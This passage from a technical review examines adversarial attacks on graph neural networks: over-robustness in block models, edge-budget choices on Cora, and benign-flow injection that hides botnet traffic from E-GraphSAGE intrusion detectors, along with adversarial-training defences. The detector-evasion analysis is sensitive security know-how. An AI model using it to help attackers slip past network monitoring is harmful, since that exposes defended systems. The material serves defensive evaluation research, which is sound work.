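where $F$ is the evidence from the node's features, $s$ is the number of neighbours in that class and $o$ the number in the other. With these settings the logarithm is 1.44, so each edge multiplies or divides the odds by about 4.2. For a node with typical features, $F$ is $K^2/2$.

When $K = 1$, a node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other has log odds of $0.5 + 2 \times 1.44 = 3.38$, or about 29 to 1 in favour of its class. Adding two neighbours of the other class reduces the odds to 1.6 to 1. Adding a third makes them 2.6 to 1 against, so a classifier that keeps the old label after three or more such additions is over-robust.

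Deleting a same-class edge shifts the log odds by the same amount as adding an edge to the other class. The Bayes classifier also gives the same answer whichever other-class node the attacker picks, because it uses the neighbours' labels and not their features. A graph convolutional network uses the features, so the choice greatly affects its prediction. Gosch and colleagues could therefore vary the strength of an attack without changing its effect on the best-supported label.

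### How often the best-supported label changes

The table shows the percentage of test nodes for which the Bayes classifier's prediction changed after the researchers added edges between those nodes and nodes of the other class.

| Edges added | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| The node's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
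| The node's degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The original Nettack tests use a budget of the node's degree plus two. At $K = 1$, this budget changes the best-supported label of nearly every node, so an attack that almost always succeeds with it is poor evidence that the model is weak. A single edge seldom changes that label. If Cora resembles these graphs, most of the predictions that flip there after one edge is added are real errors by the classifier.

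Nettack's rule against distorting the degree distribution doesn't stop edge changes from altering a node's class. Swapping endpoints between an edge within one class and an edge within the other produces two edges between the classes, while every node keeps its degree. Gosch and colleagues also tried the rule on a second kind of synthetic graph, in which a few nodes have many edges, and it made almost no difference to the over-robustness they measured.

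### How much robustness is over-robustness

For each model, Gosch and colleagues counted how many changes could be made without altering a node's predicted label, and divided that count by the node's degree. They then calculated what share of this robustness lay beyond the point where the Bayes classifier's prediction had changed. The results below are for $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to the degree. The weak attack links the target node to the nodes of other classes with the most similar features. GR-BCD is an adaptive attack that uses the gradients of the model under test.

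| Model | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| Graph attention network | 29.2% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3% | 17.7% | – |
| Label propagation | 13.7% | 5.4% | – |
| Graph convolutional network with label propagation | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Features only, no graph | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |

The same graph convolutional network can be too sensitive to some added neighbours and not sensitive enough to others. Neighbours with very different features change a node's predicted label too early, while other-class neighbours with familiar features barely affect the prediction because their features support the old label. Under the weak attack, the network's over-robustness is not far below that of a model that never uses the graph.

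Label propagation spreads the known labels along the edges by repeated averaging. In the combined model, the network's predictions fill in for nodes whose labels are unknown. The combination also raised accuracy at $K = 0.5$ from 71.5% to 86.1%, against 90.3% for the Bayes classifier. This suggests that much of the over-robustness comes from missing information, since an ordinary graph neural network, unlike the Bayes classifier, does not use the true labels of a node's neighbours when it makes a prediction. A security team that has confirmed the status of only a few machines could not close the gap as easily.

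Over-robustness can also distort comparisons between models. When the attack added edges to random nodes in the other class, label propagation looked like the least robust method at every $K$. After correcting for changes in the best-supported label, it was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5. With GR-BCD, the corrected and uncorrected scores were similar, since a strong attack usually changes the model's prediction before the best-supported label changes. This is another reason to prefer adaptive attacks.

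Gosch and colleagues also prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when classifying a newly added node. The Bayes classifier has the lowest error and, by definition, has no adversarial or over-robust examples when measured against itself. The proof does not establish whether common graph neural networks can represent such a classifier.

### More than ten edges on Cora-ML

For real graphs, Gosch and colleagues could only count how many edges they could add without changing a prediction. They trained a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML and took correctly classified test papers. They then connected each test paper to papers of one wrong class, starting with those most similar to it, until the prediction changed. For the median paper with a single neighbour, they could add more than ten edges without changing the prediction.

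That seems to contradict the finding by Chen and colleagues that one added edge can change the predicted class of about 80% of Cora papers. Most of the gap comes from how the attacks chose neighbours. Chen and colleagues looked for the worst possible neighbour, while Gosch and colleagues chose neighbours that would disturb the network little, so the same trained model could produce both results. The median may also describe an especially favourable case, because Gosch and colleagues repeated the attack for every wrong class, and their detailed plots of individual papers show the class that took the most edges to reach.

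The targets and data differed too. Chen and colleagues included misclassified papers among their targets and used 10% of the papers for training. Gosch and colleagues had labels for at least four fifths of Cora-ML. The extra labels do not explain the higher robustness, because papers withstood even more edges when Gosch and colleagues cut the training labels to 20 per class. For papers with one neighbour, the average was above 40 edges for the hardest class to reach.

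Both networks had two layers of 64 units and the same learning rate. Gosch and colleagues trained theirs for up to 3,000 rounds, compared with 200 for the other network, and kept the test papers out of the graph during training. Experiments on Cora usually leave those papers in and hide their labels. Neither study isolates the effect of these differences. But in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which used the same 10% training share as Chen and colleagues, the best attack with one change flipped more than twice as many Cora targets as the weakest, so the choice of attack alone makes a large difference.

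*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) searched for the smallest number of changes that would flip a network's prediction for each node in Cora and Citeseer. The number rose with degree, but for many nodes it was less than half the degree. In the block model, about four fifths of a node's neighbours share its class, so the surplus $s - o$ is about 0.6 of its degree. Even with useless features, it takes roughly that many added edges to change the best-supported label. By this standard, many of the flips on Cora and Citeseer took too few changes to alter the best-supported label, so they were true adversarial examples. The network also tended to be overconfident about the nodes that were easiest to flip, so its confidence would be little help in identifying them.

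### Setting a budget by degree

In the block model, the number of edges needed to change a node's best-supported label rises linearly with its degree. For $K$ up to about 3, where the graph matters to the classification, the average number needed rarely exceeds the degree. A budget of three edges is therefore modest for a node with 30 neighbours, but it is enough to replace most of the evidence about a node with two.

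Budgets for a whole graph are worse in this respect. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out that 5% of the edges in Cora-ML is 798 changes, while most papers in that network have fewer than three neighbours. Their figure seems to count each edge in both directions, which would make it 399 separate edges, but either number is enough to rewire many neighbourhoods completely. They also limit the changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down, or a quarter on their largest network. With an overall budget of 25%, attacks cut a graph convolutional network's accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.5% to 38.0% without the local limit and to 48.5% with it.

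The local limit also matters for adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on graphs altered by an attack. On a small social network, a flexible model trained this way without the limit learned to ignore the edges almost entirely, but it continued to use them when trained with the limit. On Cora-ML, the same type of model trained with the limit kept 74.4% accuracy under the 25% attack.

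A budget of half the degree, rounded down, allows no added edges for a node with one neighbour. The block model partly supports this limit, because one added neighbour of the other class cancels the evidence from the original neighbour and leaves only the node's features as evidence of its class. But the limit also excludes many of the nodes that are easiest to flip with one edge. Evaluations could avoid choosing a single budget by reporting results for each ratio of added edges to degree and listing single-edge results separately.

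All these limits describe how much change leaves the evidence intact. They don't restrict how many connections a compromised computer can open, and a detector has to work however many it opens.

### A compromised node stays malicious

In the office network, laptop C is infected whichever machines it contacts, so no added edge can change its true status. A detector that still classifies it as malicious after edges are added is right, and over-robustness seems not to apply.

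In the block model, the coin flip fixes a node's class before it has any edges, so edges that an attacker adds later do not change the class. The Bayes classifier changes its answer only because it assumes that every edge arose with probability $p$ or $q$, which is not true of the attacker's edges. If compromised machines link to benign ones as often as benign machines do, an edge to a benign machine is equally likely under either label. It then adds nothing to the log odds, and the best classifier for that setting would ignore it. The same objection applies to citation networks, since a paper's topic depends on its text, which extra citations do not change.

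One reason to extend the argument to compromised machines is that a detector's only inputs are features and edges. If a compromised machine ends up with the same features and neighbours as some benign machine, any rule that flags one flags the other. A detector that ignores benign neighbours also loses the evidence that would clear a healthy machine with odd traffic, so its higher recall comes with more false positives. At $K = 1$, the Bayes classifier is 91.7% accurate with the graph and 68.4% without it. At $K = 4$, the figures are 99.0% and 97.5%, so ignoring the graph lowers accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. How much a detector should rely on benign neighbours therefore depends on how clearly a machine's own behaviour reveals the compromise.

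Both arguments hold, but they apply to different questions. Recall has to be calculated from a node's true status, however strong the evidence that it was benign. We can use the Bayes classifier to see what we would have to give up to avoid a missed detection.

In *Revisiting Robustness*, Gosch and colleagues discuss this case only briefly, suggesting label propagation as a defence when an attacker takes over a clean node, such as a social media account, and tries to stay undetected. This makes sense if the account starts linking to malicious ones, because an over-robust classifier would keep labelling it benign. Benign-node injection instead adds benign neighbours to make a malicious node look benign. On the citation networks, label propagation alone generally changed its prediction after fewer than half as many added edges as the graph convolutional network needed, so it might label a compromised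 node benign sooner. Against stronger attacks on the synthetic graphs, however, adding label propagation often made networks harder to fool.

A detector could instead count a node's links to known malicious machines against it and give little weight to benign links that the node could have opened itself. However, a compromised machine could then get healthy ones flagged just by contacting them.

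## A network traffic detector trained on added benign connections

A detector's owner can train it on graphs that contain misleading benign links, instead of discounting benign links. In a 2025 IEEE symposium paper, Galli and colleagues tried this on detectors of malicious network traffic. The trained detectors became much harder to fool with random benign connections, but nobody has yet tested them against connections chosen to defeat them.

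### Flow graphs and line graphs

Network equipment often records traffic as flows. A flow record summarises one exchange between two endpoints, with features such as duration, byte count and packet count. An endpoint here is an IP address and a port number, so one computer can appear as many endpoints.

In a flow graph, each endpoint is a node and each flow is an edge, so finding malicious traffic means classifying edges. In the corresponding line graph, each flow is a node, and two nodes are connected if their flows share an endpoint. The flow features then belong to nodes, so an ordinary node-level classifier can label the flows.

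If each edge in the office network is one flow, its line graph has five nodes and six edges. A new flow from C to B2 adds one edge to the flow graph, but in the line graph it adds a node with four edges, two to the flows at C and two to the flows at B2. If the flow between C and M is malicious, that flow gains a benign neighbour, so in a line graph the attack is benign-node injection. Line graphs can become very large, because an endpoint with $k$ flows produces $k(k-1)/2$ edges, or 499,500 for a server endpoint with 1,000 flows.

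Galli and colleagues used flow graphs and the E-GraphSAGE detector, which classifies edges from the representations of their endpoint nodes. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about node-level classifiers.

### How E-GraphSAGE labels a flow

Lo, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *E-GraphSAGE*, adapted GraphSAGE to graphs whose features are on the edges. Every node starts with the same features, a list of ones. In each layer, a node averages the features of its flows and places the result beside its previous representation:

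$$a_v^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|E(v)|}\sum_{uv \in E(v)} e_{uv}^{(k-1)}, \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{(k)}\left[h_v^{(k-1)} \,\Vert\, a_v^{(k)}\right]\right).$$

Here $E(v)$ is the set of flows at $v$, $e_{uv}$ holds the features of a flow between $u$ and $v$, and $\Vert$ is concatenation. After two layers, the model represents that flow as $[h_u^{(2)} \,\Vert\, h_v^{(2)}]$, and a final layer labels it.

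The features of the flow being classified reach the final layer only through the averages at its two endpoints. If an endpoint's only flow is malicious, one added benign flow makes up half of that endpoint's average. GraphSAGE's separate copy of a node's own features gives no protection here, because those features are all ones.

### Three changes to the test graph

Galli and colleagues took their three attacks from *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024). They are evasion attacks that only add to the graph, leaving the existing flows unchanged. An endpoint counts as compromised if its IP address is the source of any malicious flow.

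| Change to the test graph | Amount | Effect on undefended E-GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Benign flows from compromised endpoints to random ones | 1 to 20 per compromised endpoint | Largest loss of detection, often after one flow |
| Malicious flows from compromised endpoints to random ones | 1 to 20 per compromised endpoint | Slower loss, sometimes followed by a recovery |
| New endpoints linked to compromised ones by benign flows | 1 to 1,000 new endpoints in total | Little loss until there are more than 100 |

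Both papers used two public datasets. CTU-13 contains traffic from botnets, which are groups of infected computers under remote control, and TON-IoT contains attacks on internet-connected devices. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of five botnets and eight other types of attack, with ten benign flows for every malicious one.

Adding one benign flow per compromised endpoint hid most of the botnets' malicious traffic from E-GraphSAGE. The TON-IoT classifiers were usually somewhat more robust. The dilution formula would predict this difference, because the botnet graphs are sparser. In the graphs Galli and colleagues built, endpoints averaged fewer than three flows for the botnets and at least five for the TON-IoT attacks.

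The added benign flows hardly affected the classifier for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Venturi and colleagues suggest that this was because its test set had only 202 compromised endpoints, which limited the attacker's influence. But the classifier for the Menti botnet failed badly, even though its test set had 201.

The number of malicious flows per endpoint is a better explanation. The denial-of-service test set had 4,630 malicious flows, or about 23 per compromised endpoint, while Menti had 204, or about one each. Suppose a malicious flow scores 0.8 and a benign one scores −0.8. Adding one benign flow to an endpoint with a single malicious flow lowers its average score to zero, but an endpoint with 23 malicious flows still averages 0.06 after 20 benign flows are added.

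Adding malicious flows also lowered detection, which dilution does not explain, since those flows should keep the average suspicious. The classifiers may have learned patterns specific to each attack, and connections to random endpoints may have disrupted those patterns. Detection often rose again as the number of added malicious flows grew, and both groups of researchers think the additional flows formed patterns the classifiers could recognise.

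The result for new endpoints is also less reassuring than it looks, because the attacks in the table add very different numbers of flows. Adding 100 new endpoints with one flow each adds only 100 flows, while adding one benign flow per compromised endpoint adds 13,755 for Neris, the largest botnet in the tests by Venturi and colleagues. In E-GraphSAGE's first layer, a benign flow has the same effect on the compromised endpoint's average whether it leads to a new endpoint or an existing one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that flows to new endpoints are less useful to an attacker than flows to existing ones.

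### A node-level classifier on the same traffic

Venturi and colleagues also tested a node-level classifier, LineGraphSAGE, which applies ordinary GraphSAGE to line graphs made from the altered flow graphs. It generally caught more of the malicious traffic than E-GraphSAGE under all three kinds of change. But on most of the botnets, its detection rate still fell below half once each compromised endpoint had more than five extra benign flows.

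Line graphs seem to be less sensitive to some changes in the network. This is probably partly because each flow is a node whose own features contain evidence, and GraphSAGE keeps added flows from diluting those features.

Using neighbours did protect both detectors from a different attack, in which Venturi and colleagues altered the malicious flows themselves, increasing their duration and their byte and packet counts. On CTU-13, this eventually cut the detection rate of a random forest, a standard classifier that judges each flow separately, to about 10%, but it only slightly lowered the rates of the two graph-based detectors.

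### Training on reassigned flows

In the basic form given by *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell\left(f_\theta(A', X), y\right),$$

where $A$ is the original set of edges, $\Phi(A)$ contains the permitted alterations of it, $X$ holds the features and $y$ the correct labels. The inner step finds the alteration $A'$ that most increases the model's error $\ell$, and the outer step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error.

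The method works well for images, but Gosch and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was not yet established as a defence against changes to a graph's edges. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* also treats the problem as unsolved, because the earlier improvements had come from additional techniques.

Galli and colleagues use a cheaper version that replaces the search for the worst alteration with random sampling:

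1. Train the detector for 100 epochs, or passes over the training data, on the unaltered flow graph.
2. Copy a random sample of benign flows and give each copy two new endpoints that have few flows of their own. Keep the traffic features and the benign label unchanged, and leave the original flows in the graph.
3. Continue training for another 100 epochs on the enlarged graph. Raise the intensity of the alteration from 1 to 5 in steps of one, every 20 epochs.

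The intensity controls how many flows the method copies, although Galli and colleagues do not make its unit clear. They start with clean data so that the detector learns to tell benign from malicious traffic before the altered flows make this harder. They cap the intensity because larger alterations could make the detector worse on ordinary traffic.

They chose endpoints with few flows because, as on citation networks, these are easier to flip. They took endpoints whose degree is below the first percentile, which presumably means all endpoints with a single flow, since none can have fewer. The average endpoint in the Menti training graph takes part in 1.7 flows, so at least 30% of endpoints must have exactly one, far more than the 1% that the rule suggests.

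The defender does not need to know which endpoints are compromised. By chance, some copied flows will be added to endpoints that also have malicious flows, which keep their malicious labels in training. The detector can then learn that a benign flow at one end of a connection doesn't make the connection safe. The hardened detectors may also have learned to rely more on the other end, where the attack usually adds nothing, but Galli and colleagues did not examine this.

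### Detection before and after hardening

Galli and colleagues first compared the detectors on unaltered traffic. Precision is the share of flagged flows that are malicious, and the F1 score combines it with recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The table gives averages over the classifiers for each dataset.

| Measure | CTU-13, baseline | CTU-13, hardened | TON-IoT, baseline | TON-IoT, hardened |
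|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| Recall | 0.940 | 0.953 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| F1 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.995 |

Hardening did not damage ordinary performance overall, but it made the detector flag more traffic. The change was largest for the Virut botnet, where the F1 score stayed at 0.945 while recall rose from 0.913 to 0.944 and precision fell from 0.979 to 0.947. In a test set with 6,469 malicious flows, the detector caught about 200 more of them and raised about 215 more false alarms. This trade-off would be worse on a real network where malicious flows are much rarer than the test set's one in eleven, because false alarms would grow with the benign traffic.

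The largest improvement under attack was for Menti. When the attack added benign flows from compromised endpoints, the detection rate averaged over all perturbation steps (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 added flows) rose from 0.027 for the baseline to 0.926. This average must exclude the unaltered graph, because both versions detected every malicious flow there. An average of 0.027 over five steps means that the baseline detected at most about 14% of Menti's flows at any step.

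Galli and colleagues also report clear gains in detecting the Rbot and Murlo botnets, distributed denial-of-service attacks and password attacks. The hardened detectors did better than the baselines even when the attack added many flows, but none detected everything.

### Similar changes in training and testing

The training and the main test use similar alterations. Both take benign flows from the dataset, keep their traffic features and attach them to different endpoints. Galli and colleagues note that adversarial training generally works only against attacks that resemble its examples. A hardened detector may therefore be robust to randomly placed benign flows but not to added benign flows in general.

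The tests match the threat model of an outsider who knows little about the detector, but they include no adaptive attack. Training sampled alterations at random, so the hardened detector has seen typical alterations and not the worst ones. This gives no assurance about flows chosen to exploit its remaining weaknesses. The difference in effect between typical and worst-case alterations could be large, as it was on Cora between a nearly random edge and the best single edge.

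It is also unclear which part of the training helped, because Galli and colleagues did not compare endpoints that have few flows with randomly chosen ones, or test whether 100 further epochs on clean data would have had some of the same effect. A strength of the design is that the test flows form a separate graph that the detector does not see during training, as Gosch and colleagues recommend for tests of adversarial training.

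Galli and colleagues report only the detection rate (recall) under attack. They do not report how many benign flows the hardened detectors wrongly flagged once those flows shared endpoints with malicious ones, so the improvement for Menti could have come with extra false alarms.

### False alarms under node injection

Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025), in *REAL-IoT*, found that E-GraphSAGE's recall can stay the same while its false alarms increase sharply. They added nodes equal to 5%, 10% or 20% of the graph's original nodes. At 20%, recall was 0.84, compared with 0.83 without the attack, but precision fell from 0.94 to 0.80 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.73. These figures imply that the share of benign flows wrongly flagged rose from about 4% to more than half.

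Unlike the attacks Galli and colleagues used, this one injects nodes that represent additional attack traffic instead of benign cover for a compromised machine. The graph also has one node per IP address, so a machine's flows are not split among many endpoints. Both differences may help explain why recall held up. Removing up to 30% of the edges had almost no effect, which again fits the finding on citation networks that additions do more harm than deletions.

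Zhan and colleagues also found large drops in accuracy even without added benign connections. After they converted several datasets to a common format, E-GraphSAGE was 98% accurate on one, 64% on another and 68% on a merged dataset. On 4,161 flow records from a network of five Raspberry Pi computers, it had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.87. The attacks on that network were traffic floods and a port scan, and nobody tried to hide them with benign connections. A detector hardened on one network's traffic could lose some accuracy on another even if an attacker adds no connections.

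As a defence, Zhan and colleagues asked language models to identify nodes affected by the injected traffic and then removed them. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, GPT-4o flagged 197 correctly and 58 wrongly, and removing these nodes raised the F1 score of an attention-based detector from 0.821 to 0.838. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 164 nodes, all wrongly, and the score fell to 0.673. Both models are old, so these results are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

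### Chosen edges and inaccurate detectors

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, tested three detectors against an attacker who knows the model and chooses the edges carefully. The detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag unlikely connections. The study left out E-GraphSAGE because it needs labelled examples of attacks, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of Galli and colleagues. An attack counted as successful only if the detector classified both the malicious connection and the added ones as normal.

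The table shows the success rate on two public datasets, LANL and OpTC, and on a large company's traffic, into which the researchers had merged simulated attacks.

| Detector | LANL, 2 edges | LANL, 5 edges | OpTC, 2 edges | OpTC, 10 edges | Company, 50 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGRNN | 68% | 100% | 0% | 28% | 4% |
| EULER | 100% | 100% | 38% | 100% | 0% |
| ARGUS | 100% | 100% | 20% | 98% | 21% |

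The detectors seem much more robust on the company's traffic, but were also much less accurate on it. They wrongly flagged 6.5% to 26% of normal traffic, depending on the detector and the simulated attack. In one test, ARGUS detected 528 malicious events and raised about 1.5 million false alarms.

Wang and colleagues found that the added edges that best concealed an attack tended to get flagged themselves. A detector that wrongly flags a lot of normal traffic can therefore look robust, because it leaves the attacker fewer usable edges. The detectors hardened by Galli and colleagues are not an example of this, since they were precise on unaltered traffic, but only their false positive rate under attack could show whether they stayed precise.

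Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, avoid part of this problem by considering only the eight combinations of detector and dataset in which the detector initially caught some malicious connections. Two chosen edges hid every detected malicious connection in three of these combinations, and 20 edges were enough in six.

They also built a simple detector that scores each network event without aggregating over a graph, so this attack has no neighbourhood to change. It had the best average precision (a measure that combines precision across all alarm thresholds) on two of four datasets, while graph-based models did better on the other two. Dropping the graph may also bring back the older weakness to changes in the traffic's own features, which had cut the random forest's detection rate to about 10%.

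## How whole-graph classifiers combine their nodes

A graph-level classifier's readout combines the representations of all the nodes, so benign nodes anywhere in the graph can dilute the evidence from malicious ones. The type of readout determines whether this dilution works and, if so, how many benign nodes it takes.

### Four benign nodes anywhere in the graph

Take a graph of 20 nodes with final suspicion scores between 0 and 1. Five nodes score 0.8 and fifteen score 0.1. The readout is a mean, and the classifier flags the graph if the result is at least 0.25. Here it is

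$$\frac{5 \times 0.8 + 15 \times 0.1}{20} = 0.275,$$

so the classifier flags the graph. Three more nodes with scores of 0.1 lower the mean to 0.252, and a fourth lowers it to 0.246, which removes the flag.

The arithmetic is the same as for node-level dilution, except that the neighbourhood is the whole graph, so the new nodes don't need an edge to any malicious node. They can be far enough away that all five malicious scores stay at 0.8, and a node-level classifier would still flag those five nodes. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) notes that nodes and edges outside a node's receptive field do not affect its label.

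An attacker can weaken this protection by adding edges that enlarge a node's receptive field and bring distant nodes within reach, as *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) points out. The protection also disappears in many graph transformers, the models that *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) attacks. In these models every node can attend to every other node, so each node's receptive field is the whole graph.

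An attacker can also change the graph's label by changing the scores of existing nodes. An added edge changes the representations of nodes near its two ends, and the readout combines those changes. If one node's score changes by $\delta$, a sum changes by $\delta$ and a mean over $n$ nodes changes by $\delta/n$. The table compares the effect of lowering one malicious node's score from 0.8 to 0.1 with that of adding four benign nodes.

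| Readout | Flags the graph at | Original graph | Four benign nodes added | One malicious node hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.246 | 0.240 |
| Sum | 5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Max | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the classifier takes the mean over the nodes, hiding a single node removes the flag, even though four nodes still look malicious. Larger graphs need more changes. In a graph of 200 nodes with the same proportions, the attacker has to hide eight nodes or add 34.

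Adding benign nodes does not dilute the sum here, because it uses raw scores and each benign node raises the total. For the same reason, the classifier would wrongly flag a healthy graph of 50 nodes, whose scores of 0.1 add up to 5. If the model instead subtracted 0.25 from each score, adding four benign nodes would remove the flag under a sum too.

The max readout takes the largest node score, which adding benign nodes cannot lower. An attacker would have to hide all five malicious nodes. But one benign node with an unusually high score is enough to flag the whole graph.

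A real max readout gives less protection than this example suggests, because each node has a list of numbers instead of one score, and the readout takes the largest value at each position separately. Some positions may hold evidence that a graph is benign, and an added node can raise those values. Added benign nodes are harmless only if a higher value never moves the final classifier towards a benign label.

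### Attacks on both levels in 2018

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, attacked both node-level and graph-level classifiers. The graph-level classifiers had to predict whether a random graph had one, two or three separate pieces. A simple program can compute the correct answer, so the researchers could reject any change to the graph that altered it. This ensured that every successful attack made the classifier give a wrong answer, which is hard to guarantee on citation networks.

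They compared three attacks that need different amounts of information. The gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which edge changes would increase its error most. The genetic attack uses only the model's confidence, and repeatedly combines and mutates the most successful changes. The third attack uses reinforcement learning to train a program, by trial and error, to pick edges. The table gives the accuracy of a four-layer model on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes and of a graph convolutional network on Cora.

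| Attack | Graph level | Node level (Cora) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 81.0% |
| Random | 82.8% | 78.5% |
| Gradient | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| Genetic | 53.7% | 71.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% | 71.2% |
| Every permitted change | – | 70.7% |

At the node level, the gradient attack was nearly as good as trying every permitted change, but at the graph level it was much worse than the genetic attack. The columns don't show which level is more fragile, because the node-level attacks could only delete a single edge within two hops of the target.

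Dai and colleagues suggest that the readout causes this difference. A mean readout gives every node's representation the same weight, $1/n$, which spreads the gradient evenly over the graph and makes many possible edges look about equally useful. This makes harmful edges harder to find with gradients, but the genetic attack shows that they still exist.

Adding layers did not reliably improve robustness to the genetic attack. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, accuracy after the attack rose from 40% with two layers to 86% with five, but on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes it fell from 60% to 42%.

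The reinforcement learning attack also worked on new graphs without access to the model's predictions for them. Against a five-layer model on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, it cut accuracy on a second test set from 99% to 45%. The model therefore made consistent mistakes that an attacker could learn from other graphs.

Dai and colleagues illustrated three successful graph-level attacks. In two, the added edge joined nodes that were previously four hops apart, and in the third, nodes two hops apart. Each edge stayed within one connected component, so the number of components did not change. The model had four layers and could in principle have used information from four hops away, but it had evidently not learned to do so reliably. Three examples are too few to establish a general pattern.

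### Where harmful edges lie in real graphs

Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, looked for patterns in real datasets. Their attack, GRABNEL, uses only the probabilities that a classifier outputs. Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model to the results so far to predict which changes are likely to work, then chooses the next change to try. GRABNEL commits to one edge change at a time and stops when the label flips.

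On PROTEINS, a dataset in which each graph is a protein, GRABNEL cut a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 71.7% to 10.8%. Random search cut it to 19.5% and a gradient attack only to 50.6%, so testing with the gradient attack alone would have made the model look far more robust than it was. But the same gradient attack cut the accuracy of GIN, another common network, to 11.9%.

The budget was large, at 3% of the square of the number of nodes, or 48 edge changes for a protein with 40 nodes. These results therefore show how badly a classifier can fail more than how few changes are needed to make it fail.

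Wan and colleagues found that harmful changes tended to cluster, often sharing an endpoint. When they allowed new edges only between nodes within two hops of each other, the attack on PROTEINS succeeded about as often as it did without that limit. An attacker who can change only one part of a graph may therefore succeed almost as often as one who can change any part, even though the label depends on the whole graph.

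Many changes also altered the graph's communities, or groups of densely connected nodes. Attacks on the graph convolutional network tended to merge or break up communities, while attacks on GIN tended to make them more distinct. Wan and colleagues found these patterns by inspecting examples and did not measure how common they were.

The test of GRABNEL closest to benign-node injection was on a detector of fake news on Twitter. Each graph was a discussion, with accounts as nodes and replies or retweets as edges. The attacker could not alter existing accounts or posts, but could add new accounts equal to 5% of the existing number. Each new account could have no more edges than the average existing account. GRABNEL reduced the detector's effectiveness by a third, and random search also did fairly well because the discussions were small.

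In the 20-node example, a 5% budget would allow only one new node, which is too few to remove the flag by dilution. The new Twitter accounts may therefore have worked partly by changing the representations of the accounts they linked to. They linked to accounts at the edge of the discussion and almost never to the original tweet. Low-degree nodes were useful targets on citation networks too, but the reason is less obvious for a graph-level model, because a change to a well-connected node affects more neighbours, all of which enter the readout.

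Foth and colleagues made injection more realistic by adding real accounts from other discussions, with their actual features. The altered graphs were still valid retweet trees, and the attack did not change the original news item. To choose accounts using gradients, they weighted each candidate in the readout by its estimated probability of being connected to the graph.

Changing 2% of the edges this way could halve the accuracy of some graph transformers. An ordinary graph convolutional network was considerably more robust than several of them, though one transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust. Injected nodes therefore had very different effects on models with similar tasks, and attending to the whole graph did not make a model safer.

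### Bounds for sum, mean and max

Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, asked how much of this vulnerability comes from the readout. They measure it by how far a model's output $f$ moves on average when someone alters the graph:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon[f] = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(\tilde{A},\tilde{X}) - f(A,X)\rVert_2\right].$$

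Here $A$ holds the edges, $X$ holds the features, and a tilde marks the altered versions. The average covers graphs from the dataset and all alterations of them within a distance $\epsilon$, where the distance is

$$\min_P \left(\lVert A - P\tilde{A}P^\top\rVert_2 + \lVert X - P\tilde{X}\rVert_2\right).$$

$P$ is a reordering of the nodes, so renumbering them does not count as a change. A model is $(\epsilon,\gamma)$-robust if its average movement $\mathcal{R}_\epsilon[f]$ is at most $\gamma$.

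Unlike the usual definition, this one averages over alterations instead of taking the worst case, and it measures how far the output moves, whether or not the label changes. It also compares only graphs with equal numbers of nodes, so it does not cover node injection as it stands.

Ennadir and colleagues then derive values of $\gamma$ for each readout, but only for attacks that change node features and not edges. The proofs bound the effect of each permitted feature change before averaging, so the bounds also hold in the worst case.

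The table leaves out the product of the norms of the model's weight matrices, which is a factor in all the bounds. This product limits how much the layers can magnify a change.

| Readout | Graph convolutional network | GIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\epsilon \sum_u \hat{w}_u$ | $2BLm + n\epsilon$ |
| Mean | $\frac{\epsilon}{n} \sum_u \hat{w}_u$ | $\frac{2BLm}{n} + \epsilon$ |
| Max | $\epsilon\sqrt{\min\{n,d\}}\,\max_u \hat{w}_u$ | $\sqrt{\min\{n,d\}}\,(BL\max_u \deg(u) + \epsilon)$ |

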